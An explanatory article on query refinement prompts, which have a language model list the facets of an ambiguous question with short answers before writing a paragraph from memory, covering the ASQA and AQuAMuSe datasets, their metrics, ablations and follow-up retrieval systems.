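# Query refinement prompts for long-form question answering without retrieval

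## The task: answering ambiguous questions from a model's memory

Query refinement prompts are a way to get a large language model (a program trained to predict text) to answer questions that have more than one right answer. The model first writes out the different meanings or parts of the question, with a short answer to each, and then combines them into a paragraph. It works from memory, without a search engine or documents.

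The answer to "when was the first car made in america?" depends on what counts as a car. If any self-propelled carriage counts, the answer is 1871, when J.W. Carhart of Racine, Wisconsin, invented a steam-powered vehicle that could travel on wagon roads. If a car needs a gasoline engine, the answer is 1893, the year of the Duryea Motor Wagon. A reply of "1893" is correct on the second reading but omits the first, and the person asking may not know the question is ambiguous. A short paragraph that gives both dates and explains why they differ is more useful.

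An assistant could also ask which kind of car the person means, but models have seldom done so. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognized the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60 to 80% of the time. But when asked to answer the same questions, they nearly always did so without asking for clarification. Even the models that asked most often did so in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

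Reinald Kim Amplayo, Kellie Webster, Michael Collins, Dipanjan Das and Shashi Narayan, all then at Google, introduced the technique in *Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form QA* (2023). They posted a preprint in October 2022, with "QA" spelled out as "Question Answering" in the title, and presented the final version at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Toronto in July 2023.

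The work continues a line of research by Narayan on hallucination, models' tendency to generate unsupported statements. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare one-sentence summaries of 500 news articles with the articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinated material, and when a model added information from outside the article, it was wrong over 90% of the time. One remedy was to make the model plan before writing. The ACL Anthology's page on *Shashi Narayan* lists a 2021 method in which a model writes a chain of names and other entities before its summary, and a later one in which the plan is a list of questions and answers. Query refinement uses a similar planning step for a harder case, because when a model answers from memory, there is no source article to check the answer against.

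### Working from memory

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, called the task of answering without any outside text "closed-book question answering", after exams in which students must answer from memory. An open-book system retrieves passages, for example from Wikipedia, and places them in the model's input next to the question.

Roberts and colleagues trained several sizes of T5, a Google language model, to answer from the question alone. On a set of real search queries, the score rose from 25.9 for a version with 220 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to 32.6 for one with 11 billion. They also noted that the model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure" and does not indicate where an answer came from. More recently, *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that larger versions of a small open model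 also answer more questions correctly from memory, and that a relevant passage still helps at every size, though on average it helps the larger ones less.

Three ways of preparing a model for a task come up repeatedly below:

- **Few-shot prompting** places a few worked examples, or exemplars, in the model's input, and the model continues the pattern. Its weights (its parameters) stay as they were.
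- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on many examples and changes its weights. For very large models this is expensive.
- **Prompt tuning** leaves the weights fixed and trains only a small set of input vectors, which go in front of the ordinary text.

Amplayo and colleagues identified three difficulties in answering from memory in long form, meaning with a paragraph instead of a name or a date. The first is ambiguity, as in the question about the car. The second is combining facts that may come from separate documents in the model's training data. To explain where the term "shooting brake" comes from, for example, a model has to combine its early 19th-century British use, for a vehicle that carried shooting parties, with a possible origin in the Dutch word "brik", for a cart. The third is correctness, because the model has to get every fact right, and a paragraph contains many more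 facts than a one-word answer.

Ambiguity and correctness are hard to separate in the closed-book setting. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has learned about only one of the films cannot offer both answers, even if it recognizes that a title can refer to two films. In the paper's tests, which included models up to GPT-5.5, larger models had more of the valid answers in memory, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set in the reference data.

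### The two datasets

To measure progress on these difficulties, Amplayo and colleagues used two existing datasets of questions with known answers, ASQA and AQuAMuSe. Both draw on Natural Questions, a Google collection of real search queries whose answers come from Wikipedia.

ASQA builds on an intermediate dataset, *AmbigQA*. To create it, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) took 14,042 of the queries and paid crowdworkers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each. When workers found several answers to a question, they also rewrote it once per answer, changing as little as possible, so that each rewrite had a single answer. More than half of the development and test questions had several answers.

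Many of the ambiguities become apparent only when someone looks up the answer. The first Harry Potter film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November, so "when did it come out" has two answers. Even people have difficulty finding every answer. When Min and colleagues compared the answer lists of two workers who had searched independently, the lists scored only 60.8 out of 100 for agreement. For the development and test questions, they therefore had another worker review and merge the lists.

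Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) turned these lists into paragraphs in *ASQA*, arguing that a list can leave out what a reader most needs. For example, two men ruled France in 1830, and a list of their names omits the revolution that replaced one with the other.

They started from the 7,207 questions that at least one AmbigQA worker had found ambiguous, and dropped 417 that had more than six readings, too many for one coherent paragraph. They trained 27 annotators through self-study, a video session and a five-question exam. Annotators received each question with its readings, their short answers and relevant Wikipedia text, then wrote a paragraph that covered all the answers and explained how they relate. The paragraphs in the development set average about 65 words.

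Stelmakh and colleagues also removed 474 questions because the annotators doubted the listed readings. That left 4,353 questions for training, 948 for development and 1,015 for testing. Each training question has one reference paragraph, and each development or test question has two, written by different annotators. Researchers score a model's output against these paragraphs, which serve as the gold answers.

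Some errors in the readings probably remain. Tang and colleagues found that the AmbigQA annotations were frequently incomplete or noisy, and compiled a cleaner set of 100 questions by hand. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that a question is not ambiguous merely because people answer it differently. AmbigQA treats "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" as ambiguous because the answers include a peak, a state and a country, but all three can be correct locations for the same tree. Under their stricter definition, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous are not. A system can therefore lose points on ASQA for omitting a reading whose absence few people would notice, or for including a sensible one that no annotator listed.

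AQuAMuSe (Kulkarni, Chammas and colleagues, 2020) covers the other kind of question, which has one meaning but needs several pieces of information. Its queries are ones for which Natural Questions has a long answer, typically a Wikipedia paragraph, but no short one. An example is "Why do plants drip water from their leaves". The Wikipedia paragraph serves as the gold answer, so nobody had to write new text.

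They then searched 355 million web pages for sentences close in meaning to those in that paragraph, discarded near-exact copies, and attached up to seven of the best-matching pages to each query. The intended task was to summarize the pages in response to the query. The first release had 5,519 examples, while Amplayo and colleagues used a version with 6,599 for training, 714 for development and 849 for testing. In the closed-book setting, they gave the model only the query. An open-book system also gets the web pages, which are a large advantage because they were selected for their resemblance to the gold answer.

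### Scoring the answers

No single number captures whether a paragraph is good, so Amplayo and colleagues reported several. All of them run from 0 to 100.

**ROUGE-L** measures how much the wording of an answer overlaps with that of the gold answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appear in both texts in the same order, but not necessarily side by side. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the model's answer, recall is its length divided by the length of the gold answer, and ROUGE-L is the harmonic mean of the two. For example, if the gold answer is "Howard Hawks directed the 1932 film" and the model writes "the 1932 film had Howard Hawks as director", the longest shared sequence has three words. Precision is then 3/8, recall is 3/6 and ROUGE-L is about 43 out of 100, although the two sentences state the same fact. When ASQA has two gold answers, the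 higher score counts.

**Disambig-F1** measures whether the paragraph contains the expected answers. A separate reading-comprehension model, RoBERTa, receives the generated paragraph and one of the rewritten, unambiguous questions, and extracts a short answer from the paragraph. The score for that question depends on how many words the extracted answer shares with the correct one. Stelmakh and colleagues average these scores in two steps, first over the readings of each question and then over all the questions:

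$$D_k = \frac{s_{k,1} + s_{k,2} + \dots + s_{k,n_k}}{n_k}, \qquad \text{Disambig-F1} = 100 \times \frac{D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_N}{N}$$

Here *s*<sub>*k,i*</sub> is the word overlap, from 0 to 1, between the correct short answer to reading *i* of question *k* and the answer that RoBERTa extracts for it. Question *k* has *n*<sub>*k*</sub> readings and an average score of *D*<sub>*k*</sub>, and the dataset has *N* ambiguous questions. Disambig-F1 checks for the expected answers but does not directly check whether the rest of the paragraph is true.

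**DR** combines the two scores as a geometric mean:

$$\text{DR} = \sqrt{\text{Disambig-F1} \times \text{ROUGE-L}}$$

DR is a geometric mean, so it stays low when either score is low. Stelmakh and colleagues tested a dummy system that repeats the question eight times. It scored 15.3 on ROUGE-L and 0.2 on Disambig-F1. The ordinary average of those scores is nearly 8, but the system's DR is less than 2.

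For the question "Who directed Scarface?", ASQA lists two readings, the 1932 film directed by Howard Hawks and the 1983 film directed by Brian De Palma. A paragraph that names only Hawks scores 1 on the first reading and 0 on the second, so its Disambig-F1 is 50. If its ROUGE-L is 40, its DR is the square root of 50 × 40, or about 44.7. If the paragraph also named De Palma and ROUGE-L stayed at 40, Disambig-F1 would rise to 100 and DR to about 63.2.

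AQuAMuSe has no list of readings, so Amplayo and colleagues could not use Disambig-F1 on it. They used ROUGE and a variant of **QAEval** instead. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020) introduced QAEval for evaluating summaries. QAEval picks out noun phrases in the gold answer and has one model write a question about each. A second model tries to answer the questions using only the generated text, and the score reflects the share it gets right. The variant keeps only questions that ask for new information. The main difference from Disambig-F1 is that a program writes the questions instead of a person.

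Some evidence suggests that the ASQA scores match human opinion. Stelmakh and colleagues compared answers from four systems and two groups of people on 45 questions. Disambig-F1 correlated at 99.4 out of 100 with human judgments of how many readings an answer covered, and DR correlated at 95.2 with overall preference, against 81.9 for ROUGE-L. The study was small, and the authors judged the answers themselves, though without knowing who or what had written each one.

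They also published reference scores on the development set, which help in reading any later result:

| Source of the answers | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned closed-book T5 | 33.5 | 7.4 | 15.7 |
| People who searched for themselves | 45.8 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| Annotators given the readings and context | 49.4 | 77.4 | 61.8 |

The people in the middle row answered 200 of the questions. They were given only the ambiguous question, as a model is, and had to find both the interpretations and the answers online. Their score of 39.0 is a more realistic target than the 77.4 scored by annotators who could see the correct answers.

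The annotators' Disambig-F1 of 77.4 understates how complete their paragraphs were. The exact short answer appeared in them for 98.4% of the readings, so most of the missing points reflect mistakes by RoBERTa. ROUGE-L also has a practical ceiling, because two trained annotators working from the same readings and context matched each other at only 49.4. The closed-book T5 reached about two-thirds of the annotators' ROUGE-L but less than a tenth of their Disambig-F1. Fine-tuning had taught it roughly how such a paragraph should read, but it could supply few of the answers.

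## How the prompt is built and what each part adds

To write a good paragraph about an ambiguous question, a model has to find the question's facets (its different readings or parts), recall an answer to each, and combine the answers into one coherent text. An ordinary few-shot prompt shows the model only questions and finished paragraphs, so the model has to do all of this while it writes. Amplayo and colleagues moved some of this work ahead of the paragraph by adding a short text, called the query refinement, between the question and the paragraph in each exemplar.

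When the model receives a new question *q*, it writes a refinement *r* in the style of the exemplars and then the answer *a*. A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of the whole output splits into two factors:

$$P(r, a \mid E, q) = P(r \mid E, q) \times P(a \mid E, q, r)$$

Here *E* is the instruction and the exemplars. The second factor contains *r*, so the paragraph depends on whatever the refinement lists, including any mistakes.

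### Six types of question

Amplayo and colleagues sorted questions into six types to show the model different ways a question can have several answers. They started from the ambiguity categories that Min and colleagues described for AmbigQA.

| Type | Why one short answer is not enough | Example | Facets and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | The answer depends on a condition that the question leaves out | "When did movies start being made in color?" | Any color process: 1902; three-strip Technicolor: 1935 |
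| Set-valued | The answer is a collection of items | "What are the neighboring countries of South Korea?" | To the north: North Korea; to the south: Japan |
| Time-dependent | The answer changes with time | "Where was indian independence league formed in 1942?" | March: Tokyo; June: Bangkok |
| Underspecified reference | A name or phrase can refer to several things | "When did bat out of hell come out?" | Album: 1977; TV series: 1966 |
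| Underspecified type | The kind of answer is unclear | "Who is the mayor in horton hears a who?" | Actor: Steve Carell; character: Ned McDodd |
| Needs elaboration | The question has one meaning but needs several details | "Where did 'you can't have your cake and eat it too' come from?" | Source: a letter of 1538; sender: the Duke of Norfolk; recipient: Thomas Cromwell |

They labeled 120 exemplars by hand, 20 of each type. The "needs elaboration" exemplars come from AQuAMuSe and the rest from ASQA. They left out questions that fit several types, so each exemplar shows a single kind of split.

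Some of these questions would not count as ambiguous under the stricter definition of Lee and colleagues, who treat the items of a list as a single reading. The question about South Korea would then have one meaning and two answers, with "north" and "south" serving only as labels for the answers. (Japan is mostly to the east.) The distinction matters for a system that must decide whether to ask the user a clarifying question. It matters less here, because a paragraph can include compatible answers as easily as conflicting ones.

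### Three formats for the refinement

Amplayo and colleagues tried three ways of writing the refinement. The table shows each one for the question about color films.

| Format | What comes between the question and the paragraph | Work done before the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation in a sentence | "The answer depends on what is meant by in color", plus the two possible meanings | Finding the facets |
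| Question-answer pairs | "When was the first film made that utilized any type of color?", with its date, and a similar question about Technicolor, with its date | Finding the facets and answering them |
| Answer facets (AF) | "any type of color: September 1, 1902" and "three-strip Technicolor: June 13, 1935" | Finding the facets and answering them |

AF refinement shortens the question-answer pairs by dropping question words such as "when" and anything that repeats the original question. With either format, the model already has the main answers when it starts the paragraph, whereas with the explanation it still has to recall them.

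Even the longer refinement formats leave out some of the facts in the answer. In their preprint, Amplayo and colleagues print the full answer for the color exemplar. It adds that Edward Raymond Turner shot the 1902 film as a test and died a year later without having projected it satisfactorily, and that museum curators in Bradford made the footage viewable in color in 2012. The refinement includes none of these facts, so a model that imitates the exemplar will also add facts it did not list beforehand.

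### Where the idea came from

The general idea of writing something useful before the answer comes from chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models examples that each contained a problem, the reasoning steps and the solution. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The reasoning is that the cans hold six balls, and adding these to the first five makes 11. With eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, outperformed all earlier systems on a test of math word problems.

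Wei and colleagues also tested why this worked. They had the model write a row of dots instead of reasoning, which gave it extra computation but no content, and it did about as well as with no reasoning. The same happened when the reasoning came after the answer. So for math problems, both the content of the steps and their position mattered. Amplayo and colleagues did not run similar checks on query refinement, so they cannot rule out that some of its benefit comes from the extra text alone.

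The question-answer format comes from work on summarization by several of the same researchers. Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, trained models to write a list of questions and answers, which they called a blueprint, before writing a summary. Existing datasets had no blueprints, so they generated them from the reference summaries:

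1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers, and a T5 model writes questions for them.
2. A check removes any pair whose question leads to a different answer when a model reads the summary.
3. The program cuts the summary into short claims and keeps at most one pair for each. It prefers the answer closest to the end of the claim, where sentences usually place new information.
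4. A last filter removes overlapping pairs, and the program sorts the rest by where their answers appear in the summary.

For a short text about the Shelby Mustang, a sports car, the first step produced 18 pairs and the filters left four. The check in step 2 removed a pair that gave 1970 as the last year Shelby American built the car, because the text supports 1968.

Narayan and colleagues then fine-tuned LongT5, a version of T5 for long inputs, to write both the blueprint and the summary. One variant wrote the whole plan first, and another used a plan that contained only the answers. An iterative variant planned one sentence, wrote it, and then planned the next. To measure faithfulness, they used a separate model to estimate what percentage of the sentences in each summary the source documents supported:

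| Dataset | No plan | Iterative plan | Iterative plan without unanswerable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuAMuSe | 82.5 | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| WikiCatSum (Wikipedia introductions) | 56.1 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| SummScreen-FD (TV episode summaries) | 8.4 | 20.8 | 24.1 |

Iterative planning made the summaries more faithful on all three datasets, most of all on the TV transcripts. The answers-only plan, however, lowered the score on WikiCatSum to 52.1. On AQuAMuSe, iterative planning also reduced word overlap with the reference summaries from 61.4 to 56.5, and human judges more often preferred the model without a plan.

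For the last column, Narayan and colleagues deleted pairs whose questions could not be answered from the source documents and had the model write from the shortened plan. A closed-book model cannot filter its plan this way, but query refinement has the advantage of needing no training. Others have kept developing blueprints for tasks where sources are available. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) adapts them to text that cites its sources, with plans that the model either generates or copies from the input.

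### Choosing the exemplars and assembling the prompt

The choice of examples in the prompt can greatly affect accuracy. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) reports a test of GPT-3 on 100 queries from Natural Questions. The model answered 46% correctly when the prompt contained the ten training examples most similar to each query, and 31% when it contained the ten least similar.

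Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, trained a model to find good exemplars. They counted a training example as helpful if a language model gave the correct output a high probability when the example was in the prompt. On a dataset that requires splitting complex questions into steps, random exemplars scored 1.7, exemplars that shared words with the question scored 26.0, and those the trained model found scored 31.9.

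Amplayo and colleagues used a simpler version, which they call dynamic prompting. They compared each new question with the questions in their exemplar pool using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. They put the five closest exemplars in the prompt, with the most similar one directly before the new question. The pool contained the 100 exemplars of the first five types for ASQA, and the 20 exemplars that need elaboration for AQuAMuSe.

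The selected exemplars suggest which type a new question belongs to, and no separate step classifies it. For example, a question about an album's release date might bring up the "bat out of hell" exemplar, and the model might then look for a film or TV series with the same title.

For ASQA, the prompt has these parts:

1. **An instruction.** It describes the task as answering ambiguous questions "in detail with at least two sentences".
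2. **The exemplar's question.** One example is "Who sang it's a long way to the top?"
3. **The refinement.** Under the heading "Disambiguations" there are two lines, "band: AC/DC" and "lead vocal: Bon Scott".
4. **The exemplar's answer.** The paragraph names the band and describes the song as a signature piece for Scott. It adds that Brian Johnson, who took over as singer after Scott's death in 1980, does not perform it, out of respect for him.
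5. **The new question.** It comes after all five exemplars, and the model continues with its own refinement and answer.

For AQuAMuSe, the heading is "Details" instead of "Disambiguations". To test a prompt without refinement, the researchers left out this part.

The stricter definition would also exclude the AC/DC exemplar. Lee and colleagues treat a band and its vocalist as two aspects of one answer, since it is true that both AC/DC and Scott sang the song. The exemplar therefore teaches the model to give a fuller answer more than to recognize ambiguity.

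### What each part added

Amplayo and colleagues tested the parts with PaLM 540B on the ASQA development set. Every prompt in this table had five exemplars:

| Prompt | Average words | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random exemplars | 75.5 | 33.6 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| One exemplar of each type | 62.1 | 32.3 | 22.5 | 27.0 |
| Dynamic prompting with explanations | 63.6 | 37.1 | 23.9 | 29.8 |
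| Dynamic prompting with question-answer pairs | 41.9 | 36.0 | 25.3 | 30.2 |
| Dynamic prompting with AF | 61.9 | 38.0 | 25.5 | 31.1 |
| Dynamic prompting without refinement | 66.3 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 28.8 |
| AF without dynamic prompting | 40.1 | 35.4 | 25.1 | 29.8 |

The full method, with AF and dynamic prompting, raised Disambig-F1 by 6.9 points over random exemplars. More than half of that gain, 3.9 points, came from using one exemplar of each type, without the model writing any refinement. Variety may not be the only reason, because the random exemplars came from the whole training set, while the varied ones came from a hand-labeled pool that excluded questions of mixed type.

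Refinement accounts for most of the remaining improvement. With dynamic prompting in place, adding AF raised Disambig-F1 by 2.6 points, from 22.9 to 25.5. Question-answer pairs, which like AF give a short answer for each facet, added 2.4 points, while explanations, which only identify the facets, added 1.0. Recalling the short answers before starting the paragraph therefore seems to help the model include them.

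AF and question-answer pairs differ by only 0.2 points on Disambig-F1. AF has the higher DR mainly because of its higher ROUGE-L score, and length may explain part of that gap. With question-answer pairs, the model's paragraphs averaged about 42 words, compared with about 65 in the reference paragraphs, which limits how much of the reference text they can match.

Later work suggests that models need more than a good format to find all the readings of a question. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) had models list interpretations of a request with an answer to each. On ambiguous requests for database queries, a model with 4 billion parameters that had only instructions to follow found every valid answer 3.8% of the time, and one with 235 billion parameters did so 18.3% of the time. After reinforcement learning that rewarded it for covering more of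 the valid answers, the smaller model reached 74.1%. Saparina and Lapata attribute the improvement to the training, not the format. The models were given the relevant passage or database and did not have to answer from memory, so the result mainly concerns finding the facets.

Dynamic prompting appears to help mostly with wording. When Amplayo and colleagues removed it but kept AF, Disambig-F1 fell by only 0.4 points, while ROUGE-L fell by 2.6 and the paragraphs became about a third shorter. They also varied the details of the full method, which uses five exemplars from a pool of 100 and scores 38.0 on ROUGE-L, 25.5 on Disambig-F1 and 31.1 on DR:

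| Change to the full method | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 exemplar in the prompt | 35.5 | 23.2 | 28.7 |
| 3 exemplars | 35.6 | 23.7 | 29.1 |
| 10 exemplars | 38.4 | 24.6 | 30.8 |
| Pool of 5 exemplars to choose from | 38.1 | 22.1 | 29.0 |
| Pool of 25 | 37.4 | 23.2 | 29.5 |
| Pool of 50 | 38.2 | 23.6 | 30.0 |
| BLEURT instead of BERTScore | 38.4 | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| BM25 instead of BERTScore | 38.1 | 24.4 | 30.5 |

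One well-chosen exemplar with AF scored 23.2 on Disambig-F1, compared with 18.6 for five random exemplars without it. Using ten exemplars instead of five did not help further. The choice of similarity measure made little difference. BLEURT, which also relies on a trained language model, did nearly as well as BERTScore, and BM25, which matches words, did slightly worse.

The results for pool size make the effect of dynamic prompting less clear. If the pool has five exemplars and the prompt has room for five, every question gets the same ones, and only their order can change. This is almost the same as having no dynamic prompting, yet Disambig-F1 was 22.1 and the average length 69 words with the pool of five, compared with 25.1 and 40 words in the test without dynamic prompting. The choice of exemplars in a fixed set can apparently shift Disambig-F1 by about 3 points, slightly more than refinement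 added. Choosing from 100 exemplars instead of five also improved Disambig-F1 by 3.4 points and left ROUGE-L unchanged, the opposite of what the direct test found.

Amplayo and colleagues report no significance tests for these scores, and only the result for random exemplars is an average over several runs. Few-shot prompts can be very sensitive to small changes. Wei and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-3's accuracy on a sentiment test ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of the exemplars. The full method's 6.9-point gain over random exemplars is unlikely to be due to chance, but AF's 0.2-point lead over question-answer pairs could easily disappear with different exemplars.

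## How the prompts compared with other models, training and retrieval

### Smaller models and other companies' models

Amplayo and colleagues repeated the ASQA test with two smaller versions of PaLM and two OpenAI models of 175 billion parameters each. The OpenAI models were GPT-3, trained only to predict text, and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further with human feedback to follow instructions. In each cell below, the first score is for five random exemplars without refinement, and the second is for the full method, with AF refinement and dynamic prompting.

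| Model | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 23.0 → 32.4 | 9.2 → 10.0 |
| PaLM 62B | 31.3 → 35.9 | 14.5 → 18.0 |
| PaLM 540B | 33.6 → 38.0 | 18.6 → 25.5 |
| GPT-3 | 14.5 → 33.7 | 7.7 → 17.1 |
| InstructGPT | 35.4 → 34.9 | 25.0 → 23.4 |

Larger PaLM models improved more on Disambig-F1. The smallest gained 9.4 points on ROUGE-L but only 0.8 on Disambig-F1, and its paragraphs shrank from 84 words to 64, about the length of the reference answers. It seems to have picked up the form of a good answer without having the facts to put in it. The 62B model had more facts stored, and with the full method it nearly matched the 540B model with random exemplars (18.0 against 18.6).

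GPT-3 had the largest gain, but much of it came from answering more questions. With random exemplars, it gave no answer to at least half of the questions. If those blanks scored zero, the answers it did give averaged at least 15.4, not far below the 17.1 it reached with the full method.

InstructGPT did slightly worse with query refinement prompts. It already scored 25.0 with random exemplars, about the same as PaLM 540B with the full method, so its extra training may have taught it to cover several readings without being shown how. Amplayo and colleagues also note that they did not know what was in its training data, which could have included datasets of long-form answers. *Tree of Clarifications* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) later reported a small gain with the same model, from a Disambig-F1 of 24.2 with a plain prompt to 25.6 when the model first listed clarified questions and answers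 from memory. These small changes in opposite directions suggest that refinement made little difference to InstructGPT.

### Training instead of prompting

Amplayo and colleagues also combined refinement with prompt tuning, training a single input vector on their 100 labeled ASQA exemplars. For comparison, they tuned PaLM in the same way on the full training set and quoted the scores Stelmakh and colleagues reported for T5-Large fine-tuned on that set.

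| System | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, five exemplars with AF | 38.0 | 25.5 | 31.1 |
| PaLM 540B, tuned on 100 exemplars | 39.2 | 25.0 | 31.3 |
| PaLM 540B, tuned on 100 exemplars with AF | 40.3 | 25.4 | 32.0 |
| PaLM 540B, tuned on the full training set | 40.7 | 27.8 | 33.5 |
| T5-Large, closed-book | 33.5 | 7.4 | 15.7 |
| T5-Large, one retrieved passage | 40.3 | 21.2 | 29.2 |
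| T5-Large, three passages | 42.7 | 25.1 | 32.7 |
| T5-Large, five passages | 43.0 | 26.4 | 33.7 |

After tuning on 100 exemplars, AF raised Disambig-F1 by only 0.4 points, so tuning and refinement seem to provide much the same help.

According to the paper's abstract, the prompts outperform fully fine-tuned closed-book models. On ASQA, PaLM 540B scored 25.5 with the prompts and fine-tuned T5-Large scored 7.4, but most of that gap probably reflects size. PaLM 540B is roughly 700 times larger than T5-Large, which has about 770 million parameters. PaLM 8B, only about ten times larger than T5-Large, scored 10.0 with the full method. When both methods used PaLM 540B, tuning on the full set scored higher than prompting, at 27.8 against 25.5. The main advantage of the prompts is that they need little data. With 100 labeled exemplars, they came within 2.3 points of a system trained on more than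 4,000.

The much smaller T5-Large, with only three retrieved passages, reached about the same Disambig-F1 as PaLM 540B did without retrieval. Amplayo and colleagues acknowledge that systems with retrieval do better with far fewer parameters.

T5-Large also left much of the retrieved information unused. When Stelmakh and colleagues ran their reading-comprehension model directly on the five passages, it scored about 44.8, compared with 26.4 on the paragraphs T5 wrote from them. One of those paragraphs said Rick Baker won the 2017 mayoral election in St. Petersburg, Florida, although the passages named Rick Kriseman as the winner. When T5 received the readings of each question, short answers and background text that the human annotators had used, it reached 59.2. Better search or better writing can therefore improve an open-book system.

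### Results on AQuAMuSe

Amplayo and colleagues tested the same three refinement formats on AQuAMuSe, whose questions call for answers with several details, and added a version that could also choose exemplars from ASQA. The last column gives the QAEval score, which measures how much of the gold answer's content the generated answer covers.

| System | ROUGE-L | QAEval |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, random exemplars | 28.12 | 10.26 |
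| PaLM 540B with explanations | 33.62 | 12.20 |
| PaLM 540B with question-answer pairs | 31.21 | 11.50 |
| PaLM 540B with AF | 32.94 | 12.50 |
| PaLM 540B with AF and ASQA exemplars | 33.73 | 13.24 |
| PaLM 540B, tuned on the full training set | 36.56 | 14.62 |
| T5-XL, closed-book | 26.17 | 5.62 |
| T5-XL, about 8 passages | 41.53 | 19.77 |
| LongT5-XL, 30 passages | 61.43 | 39.22 |

All three formats beat random exemplars, but AF's lead over the others is less clear than on ASQA. AF scored 0.3 points higher than explanations on QAEval but lower on ROUGE-L, and explanations also matched more of the gold answers' single words and word pairs. This may be because a list of short answers is less suited to questions that have no short answer. Amplayo and colleagues did not test dynamic prompting without refinement on this dataset, so some of the improvement over random exemplars may come from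 better-matched exemplars.

The researchers added the ASQA exemplars to help the model tell types of question apart, and this raised QAEval by another 0.7 points. But it also enlarged the pool from 20 exemplars to 120, which makes a close match to any new question more likely.

Prompt tuning did poorly with so few exemplars. After tuning on the 20 from AQuAMuSe, PaLM scored 7.96 on QAEval, lower than with random exemplars in an ordinary prompt. AF raised the score to 9.13, and adding the ASQA exemplars raised it to 11.77.

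The abstract describes the results as comparable to those of open-book systems. That holds for ASQA but not for AQuAMuSe, where LongT5 with 30 passages scored almost three times as high on QAEval as the best prompt. The paper's conclusion limits the claim to ASQA.

Part of this difference comes from the web pages that open-book systems receive. These pages contain about 69% of the four-word sequences in the gold answers, so a model that copies well from them will score well. A closed-book model might correctly explain why leaves drip water and still lose points because its details differ from those in the Wikipedia paragraph. The gap in scores therefore exaggerates how much worse a closed-book model's answers would be for a reader.

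### Adding retrieval to the prompts

Amplayo and colleagues named few-shot prompting with retrieved passages as future work. The main obstacle was length, since passages and exemplars had to share a limited input. Kim and colleagues published such a system, Tree of Clarifications, later in 2023. They started from the instruction in the query refinement prompt, adapted it, and used InstructGPT as the language model:

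1. Two search systems collect more than 200 Wikipedia passages for the question, and a ranking model selects the most relevant.
2. The language model reads these passages and five exemplars similar to the question, then writes clarified questions with answers.
3. The system treats each clarified question as a new question, ranks the passages again and looks for further ambiguity. "What country has the most medals in Olympic history" can split by type of medal and then by summer or winter games.
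4. The language model checks each result against the original question and discards those that have drifted. For a question about the host of the 2022 World Cup, it should drop a correct answer about 2018.
5. Once the system has ten valid clarifications or reaches another stopping point, the model writes a paragraph from them and the passages.

The system reached a Disambig-F1 of 33.7 and a DR of 36.6 on ASQA, higher than any system in the table of trained models above. Most of the improvement came from retrieval. A simpler version without the tree scored 31.1 on Disambig-F1. Its score fell to 25.6 when Kim and colleagues removed the passages, but only to 30.5 when they kept the passages and removed the list of clarified questions. Removing the list also lowered ROUGE-L from 39.6 to 37.3. When the model has documents, listing the readings first appears to help more with the wording than with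 finding the answers.

Amplayo and Narayan also took the idea into retrieval, in *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*. The model, a version of LongT5 with 3 billion parameters, either makes up the questions in its plan or copies them from a list that a separate model has written for each passage. The results on AQuAMuSe were:

| Plan | ROUGE-L | Citation accuracy | Cited sentences that people judged fully supported |
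|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.72 | 72.64 | 46.91% |
| Questions the model writes | 63.49 | 74.16 | 49.41% |
| Questions copied from the input | 72.98 | 74.35 | 58.28% |

Plans seem to help most when they come from the documents. Copied questions improved ROUGE-L by more than 9 points, while the model's own questions barely changed it. Both kinds of plan improved the automatic score for citation accuracy by less than 2 points. Human judgments of 50 answers per system show a larger benefit from copying.

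In the same paper's comparison on ASQA, ChatGPT's answers from memory were almost as complete as those it wrote from passages, but much harder to check. They contained 38.3% of the correct short answers, against 40.4% when ChatGPT had five passages. When a program looked for supporting passages after ChatGPT had answered from memory, the citations scored 26.7, against 73.0 for the answers written from passages.

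### Where the readings should come from

A system with access to documents can list the possible readings of a question before it searches or take them from the passages it finds. *Diversify-verify-adapt* (Kim et al., 2024) presents evidence for listing them first. A single search returned passages covering every reading for only 34.6% of ASQA questions. For 15.7%, the passages contained none of the answers, and on those questions a model working from memory did better than one that used the passages.

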